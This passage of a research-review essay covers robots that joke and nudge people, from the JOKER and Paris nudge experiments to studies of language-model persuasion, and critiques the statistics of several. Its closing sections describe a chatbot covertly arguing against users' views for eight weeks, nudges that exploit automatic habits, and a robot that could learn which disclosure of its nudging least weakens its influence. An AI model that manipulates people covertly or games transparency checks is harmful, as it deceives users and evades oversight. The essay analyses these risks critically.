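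The team also hoped a robot could learn which jokes suit which people. In *Affective and social dimensions in spoken interactions with humanoid robots*, Devillers presents a program that evolves rules by keeping and recombining those that predict people's reactions well. According to one rule, women under 30 who score below 100 on a sense-of-humor questionnaire are more likely to appreciate the robot after a social joke, such as the one about the tomato. The program produced two sets of 72 rules from data on 18 people, so any one rule may describe just two or three of them. Devillers listed testing the rules' robustness as future work.

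### A robot that laughs back

The partners in Istanbul ran a better-controlled experiment. In *Analysis of Engagement and User Experience with a Laughter Responsive Social Robot* (2017), Türker, Buçinca and colleagues used Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it from behind. Forty people played a quiz with it in pairs. In ten sessions, a detector used their voices and lip shapes to identify laughter. When someone laughed, Furhat laughed back, or smiled if it was speaking. In the other ten sessions, it did not respond to laughter, and everything else stayed the same.

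The researchers measured engagement by counting four kinds of connection event: a person following the robot's gaze, eye contact, a prompt change of speaker, and a backchannel. The pace is the number of events divided by the time:

pace = *n* / *T*

A person with 30 events in four minutes, for example, has a pace of 0.125 per second, or one event every eight seconds.

The pace was higher when Furhat laughed back, regardless of how many minutes of the conversation the researchers included. They report a p-value below one in a billion. With only 40 people, a value that low would require almost no overlap between the two groups' results, so the test probably counted overlapping stretches of the same conversations as separate observations. The measure is also somewhat biased toward the laughing robot, because people's own laughs and smiles count as backchannels and laughter is contagious. But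 contagious laughter cannot be the whole explanation, because turn-taking and gaze-following also increased.

Eye contact with the robot decreased. When something amused them, most participants looked to see whether the other person was amused too. People in the nursing homes had also turned to human company when they had it.

People noticed that the laughing robot responded to their mood and found the conversation somewhat more natural, but they did not like the robot significantly more or find it significantly more entertaining. Türker and colleagues attribute this to novelty, since most participants were meeting a robot for the first time and enjoyed it in either mode. The laughing robot increased one measure of engagement without clearly increasing enjoyment, which supports the view that engagement is multifaceted.

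### The planned English and long-term studies

In 2015 the team announced two more rounds of recording. One would use an English version of the system to compare cultures. The other would bring the same volunteers back to a NAO robot that remembered their names and the jokes they had liked.

The English version reached at least the stage of a conference demonstration. In *Nao is doing humour in the CHIST-ERA joker project*, Dubuisson Duplessis, Béchade and colleagues (2015) describe prototypes that would record English-speaking volunteers at that year's Interspeech, a speech technology conference. The 2018 engagement paper mentions recordings from Trinity College Dublin, but its tables cover only the French sessions and it does not compare the two languages.

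JOKER set out to create a lasting relationship between people and a robot, but its main published results come from a single half-hour per person. Devillers announced in her slides a new data collection "in May" for a study over time, but the 2018 paper doesn't mention a second meeting with the volunteers. The repeat visits at Broca came closest to such a study, but they involved few participants and a different robot.

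### Joking machines since language models

JOKER needed a typist because the team lacked a speech recognizer suited to conversations about food. The partners in Le Mans later built one, but its language model had a perplexity of 253 on the recordings, which means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as picking from 253 equally likely words. Newer language models have removed much of this difficulty, and a robot can now make a joke out of what somebody has just said.

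Medgyesy, Galas and colleagues (2025), in *Existential Crisis*, tested humor with NAO itself, using Meta's Llama 3 model and automatic speech recognition. NAO asked 12 students questions from a health questionnaire, once with a witty remark after each answer and once without. Half the students met the joking version first, which avoids JOKER's problem of a fixed order. The students rated their enthusiasm at 4.0 on a five-point scale with the joking robot and 2.3 with the plain one. But the plain robot did not react to their answers, so they may have enjoyed getting a response as much as the joke. The small model sometimes misinterpreted what they said, or caused an awkward silence while it processed their answers. One student disliked being called a potato, and some thought jokes were inappropriate in a medical setting.

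For *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability* (Velentza and Bosser, 2026), GPT-4 wrote about four times as many jokes as the researchers needed, but people still chose which ones a robot told to 16 engineering students in France. The students found aggressive jokes funny 61 percent of the time and self-mocking ones 39 percent. They considered jokes about their classmates more appropriate than political ones. The results suggest that NAO's teasing would be funnier than its remarks about its muscles, but the study used only two jokes of each style, so the difference may reflect those particular jokes.

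Human selection made sense with the models of 2025. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compares people's and models' ratings of answers in Oogiri, a Japanese game of improvised comic replies. For overall funniness, the correlation between people's ratings and those of three leading models was between 0.17 and 0.27. People's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with empathy, while the models' correlated most strongly with novelty. Newer models may judge humor better.

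Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, showed 57 Mandarin speakers the same prewritten puns, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Both groups found the puns about equally funny, so believing that a joke comes from a machine does not seem to spoil it. In recordings of brain activity, however, the group told that an AI was the author had a weaker response at the stage when the brain registers an unexpected word, and a stronger one later, at a stage associated with emotional evaluation. The researchers suggest that people expected little of the AI and were surprised when its puns worked.

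Devillers's idea of a robot that jokes about being a robot has also been tested. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 32 people watch two AI stand-up routines online. In one, the AI joked about its life as a machine, saying for instance that its version of sleep is "defrag and reboot." The other came from a generic request for a comedy show. Viewers could press buttons for applause or laughter. If they reacted quickly and positively, the program told more jokes of the same kind, much as in JOKER, but if they didn't react, it changed its material instead of ending the show.

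The audience found the machine-themed routine funnier (an average of 4.9 against 3.7) and its performer warmer and more humanlike (5.1 against 3.8 for humanlikeness). One viewer said the machine-themed routine seemed more human "even though it was clearly saying it was an AI." The comparison is not quite fair, because that version also had detailed instructions on comic technique that the generic one lacked. Still, the result casts some doubt on the hope that such jokes keep people aware of the difference between a robot and a person.

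## Whether a robot influences people more than a speaker or a human does

The nursing-home and JOKER experiments mainly measured whether people liked a robot, laughed with it or wanted to keep it. At Broca Hospital, Pepper tried to get visitors to drink a glass of water, which raised the question of whether a machine that people enjoy talking to can also change what they do. Devillers thinks such influence could help owners control a drug addiction, but could also affect what they buy.

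Devillers's team worked with economists from RITM, a laboratory at what is now Paris-Saclay University, to study whether a robot influences people more than a speaker or a human does. The project was called Bad Nudge-Bad Robot. In 2008 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes people's behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge can benefit the person it influences, as automatic enrollment in a good pension plan does, or someone else, such as a shop that makes its online checkout very quick.

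In the project statement, RITM says that devices such as Google Home could become a means of influencing people, and that nobody regulated or evaluated them. That has partly changed in the European Union, where the AI Act has since February 2025 banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The project came under Devillers's HUMAAINE chair, which had a grant of 595,084 euros. RITM says the plan was to have a robot nudge groups of people who differed in vulnerability, and to use the results to develop tools for evaluating nudges.

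### An experiment in a primary school

In *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (2020), Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues describe an experiment at a private primary school in which 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 talked with the robot Pepper, a Google Home smart speaker or a human. The children played a game about social preferences, meaning how much people care about what others get as well as what they get themselves. In such games, a player usually decides how much of something to keep and how much to share. Each child's partner made indirect suggestions, and both Pepper and the speaker influenced the children's decisions more than the human did.

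A smart speaker has no face or limbs, so a humanlike body cannot be necessary for this effect. Novelty may explain part of it, since children probably listen more closely to a talking machine than to yet another adult at school. The researchers present the finding as a first result, and the groups were small. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest true difference that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about

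2.8 × √(2/*n*)

With 30 children per group, this comes to 0.72, a large effect. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance has inflated it.

Tony Belpaeme's team at the University of Plymouth published an independent study in 2018, *Children conform, adults resist*. They repeated a well-known experiment from the 1950s in which people say which lines match after others have given obviously wrong answers. Fox reports in *Robots influence kids, even when wrong, study finds* that children aged 7 to 9 answered correctly 87 percent of the time when alone, but only 75 percent of the time when small robots gave wrong answers. The children's wrong answers almost always matched the robots'. Belpaeme thinks children treat a robot as a character, much as they bring a doll to life when they play.

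Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* adds that 60 adults went along with other people's wrong answers but not with the robots'. The researchers did not test the children with human peers, so their study cannot show that robots sway children more than other people do. It supports the claim that robots sway children more than they sway adults, at least when the right answer is easy to see.

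### Seven ecological habits

Devillers's team then made the comparison with adults, in conversations about the environment. For *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (2022), Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues recorded 49 people over two days in December 2021 at the Collège des Bernardins, a theological and cultural center in Paris. Participants rated their willingness to adopt five habits on a scale of 1 to 5, and again after hearing a nudge about each one. The researchers' early conclusion was that a machine could influence people as much as a human could.

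They based this on the standard deviation of the changes in rating, which averaged 0.97 for the human, 0.91 for Pepper and 0.90 for the speaker across the five habits. These figures are close, but they measure how much the changes differed from person to person. If a nudge had moved everyone up by one point, the standard deviation would have been zero. People who answered carelessly the second time would have raised it.

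*Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024) reports a fuller experiment, with 98 participants, seven habits and significance tests. The participants first rated the habits in a written survey. Each then went to a room to talk with Pepper, a Google Home or one of three women from the team. A hidden operator ran the machines from a script, and the women read the same script aloud. Both machines used Pepper's high-pitched voice.

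The conversation began with small talk, then moved to imaginary dilemmas in which the greener option took more time or money, such as shopping at a local market instead of a supermarket. The partner then repeated the survey questions, with a nudge before each one and some quiz questions to disguise the purpose. The conversation ended with a second set of dilemmas, though the published analysis covers only the ratings.

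Some participants heard nudges encouraging the habits, and others heard nudges discouraging them. One encouraging nudge described whales with stomachs full of plastic bags. A discouraging one claimed that French soil is unsuitable for green beans, so farmers must use pesticides that can damage the brain. Other nudges gave plainer information, such as that electric cars cost at least 25 percent less to maintain, or that their batteries need rare metals.

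The table gives the p-value for the change in each habit's rating. The researchers treat values below 0.05 as significant, as well as the speaker's 0.05 for tote bags.

| Habit | Human | Smart speaker | Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying French green beans | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| Using tote bags | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Buying an electric car | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Using an electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
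| Taking the train | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Making cleaning products | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Replacing some animal protein | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

Ratings shifted significantly on four habits with the human and on two with each machine, and Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that the human was more influential. They also write that ratings shifted on the same habits with both machines, but in the table they shifted on beans and cars with Pepper and on tote bags and scooters with the speaker.

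The conclusion about the human does not hold up. The table contains 21 tests, so some results may be due to chance, as with Yang's many correlations. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 21 ≈ 0.0024

Only two results pass this strict correction, Pepper's on beans and the speaker's on scooters, and none of the human's do. This does not show that the machines were more influential, because the counts depend too much on how strict the test is. With a threshold of 0.10 and no correction, the human and Pepper would tie at four habits each, and the speaker would have three.

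Counting significant results is also the wrong way to compare partners. For tote bags, the p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07 are almost equally strong evidence, yet only the first two add to a partner's count. A proper test would compare how far ratings moved in the intended direction with each partner. The published test seems to combine people whom the partner encouraged with people whom it discouraged. If so, upward and downward shifts partly cancel out, and a partner that persuaded everyone could appear to have had no effect. The groups were also of unequal size, and a larger group tends to produce a smaller p-value for the same effect.

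No group answered twice without a nudge, so some of the change may come from answering aloud to someone instead of on paper. The researchers suspect that participants gave high ratings in the survey to look like good citizens. For Pepper's strongest result, the paper's example of the survey question is about imported beans, while its examples of the spoken question are about French ones. This may only be a mistake in the description, but if the wording did change, the ratings before and after are not comparable.

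There is better evidence that the nudges themselves had an effect. When the researchers grouped the results by type of nudge instead of by partner, five of 14 tests were significant, and all five remain significant after correction for 14 tests. Discouraging nudges changed ratings of beans, electric cars and scooters, and encouraging ones changed ratings of tote bags and scooters. The encouraging nudge for scooters was a joke about an accident, and the paper does not report whether it made people more or less keen on them.

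In the school experiment, machines influenced children more than a human did, but the adult experiment does not show whether the partners differed in influence. The two experiments also used different tasks and measures, so the contrast between children and adults is only suggestive.

### Interest, irritation and short answers

Students labeled the emotions in the speech of 73 of the adults. At the start, people who talked to Pepper sounded more interested than those who talked to the human. By the time the nudges came, that difference had disappeared, and people sounded bored more often with Pepper than with the human. They also sounded more hesitant with Pepper. Those who talked to the speaker sounded more irritated and bored than those who talked to the human, especially in the second half. The human amused people more than either machine did, even though all three used the same lines.

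With 17 labels, five stages and four comparisons between groups, the researchers could have run 340 tests, for which the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00015. The p-values for boredom with both machines at the end and for irritation with the speaker are well below this threshold, but the p-value for early interest in Pepper, 0.008, is above it. The figures on hesitation are also doubtful, because the row comparing Pepper with the human is almost identical to the row comparing Pepper with the speaker, which looks like a copying error.

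Kalashnikova and colleagues attribute the negative reactions to disappointment, since the scripted machines could not answer questions. Some people who got the speaker may also have hoped for the robot. At Broca, the researchers had suggested that the surprise of meeting Pepper wore off by a second visit, whereas in this experiment interest faded within a conversation of about 13 minutes.

The researchers also report that people who changed their ratings sounded more interested during the nudges and less confident early on. The p-value for interest during the nudges is 0.0002 in their text but 0.01 in their table. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the team chose which recordings to label by looking for clear changes in ratings, yet classed 22 of the 73 people as not nudged.

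In 2023 Natalia Kalashnikova and colleagues used the recordings to compare how 71 of the French-speaking participants talked to the human, Pepper and the speaker. Participants talked to the human faster, in longer utterances and with more disfluencies, such as "euh" (the French "um"). Speech to Pepper and speech to the speaker both differed significantly from speech to the human, but not from each other. Multiplying the average number of turns by their average length in the 2024 paper gives a total speaking time of about six minutes with the human, three with the speaker and two and a half with Pepper.

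Pepper has a head, arms and eyes, but people spoke to it much as they spoke to a loudspeaker, which limits what anthropomorphism can explain. Filled pauses often signal that the speaker is about to go on, and people have less reason to produce them for a machine that seems to wait for a keyword. Reeves and Nass's claim that people apply social rules to machines without noticing may still hold for politeness or turn-taking, but it does not extend to every feature of speech.

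But both machines used the same voice, which may be why people spoke to them alike. The results for pitch were less clear-cut. Women's average pitch followed the same pattern over the conversation with the speaker as with the human, while men's followed the pattern that women's showed with Pepper. A machine that converses fluently might well elicit longer and more natural speech.

### Persuasion by language models

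The scripts predate fluent conversational AI. The team gave every partner the same words, and so tested whether it matters who delivers a message. That is a reasonable question, but the design leaves out the ability to choose words, which is what makes current systems persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. It also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

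All of this took place in text, and speech might remove some of the advantage, because a talking robot can deliver information only as fast as a person can listen. The robot's voice and body might add some influence, but the Paris experiments are too weak to establish this.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes a design closer to Devillers's. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in arguing with something that could not be persuaded. This agrees with the result for the children but conflicts with the 2024 conclusion about adults. It also suggests that keeping people aware that a machine is a machine, as Devillers hopes to do, may have the odd effect of making them easier to persuade.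 The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, on which few people have strong views.

One objection to all these experiments is that everyday life is different. In Paris, the participants had volunteered for a study of ecology and machines. They answered on a scale of 1 to 5 within seconds of a nudge, with two members of the team in the room, and nobody checked what they bought afterwards.

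*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a longer and more realistic test with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on universal basic income when the subject came up. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted views about ten times as much. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive effect of AI in studies has carried over to the outside world.

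This is reassuring about politics, but less so about the people Devillers worries about. A companion robot could bring up the same subject every day with a child or an isolated person who has grown fond of it. Its owner has no firm opinion on many of the choices it might influence, such as which brand to order. The eight-week experiment did not test any of these situations.

### Devillers's safeguards

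Devillers wants developers to evaluate a system before it reaches users and to take responsibility for its design. She asks that its workings be transparent and explainable, that it be fair and loyal to its users, and that humans keep control. She also calls for long-term studies of how people and machines adapt to each other, which her team's short experiments cannot replace.

In *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023), Devillers's student Ali Mehenni modeled an agent that can personalize its nudges. Devillers warns about such agents, but researchers can hardly measure how strongly one influences people without building it. Another of her students, Kalashnikova, worked on recognizing nudges in conversation in *Towards detection of nudges in Human-Human and Human-Machine interactions* (2024), which could help an inspector or a user notice them.

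The 2022 paper proposes an ethical line between nudges that make people reflect and nudges that work on automatic habits. The first kind may leave people free to decide, but the researchers would regard the second as merely manipulative. They also expect the second kind to work better, so companies that want results would have a reason to choose it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a similar distinction between persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the claim about pesticides in French beans comes close to manipulation, though it is phrased as information.

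One remedy is to make the robot disclose that it is nudging. But Calboli (2022), in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, points out that a robot can tailor the disclosure to each user and record how different combinations of nudge and disclosure affect that person's choices, a difficulty that hardly arises with human nudgers. The robot could therefore learn which honest-sounding disclosure weakens its influence least. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare people's choices with and without the nudge, after they have heard the disclosure.
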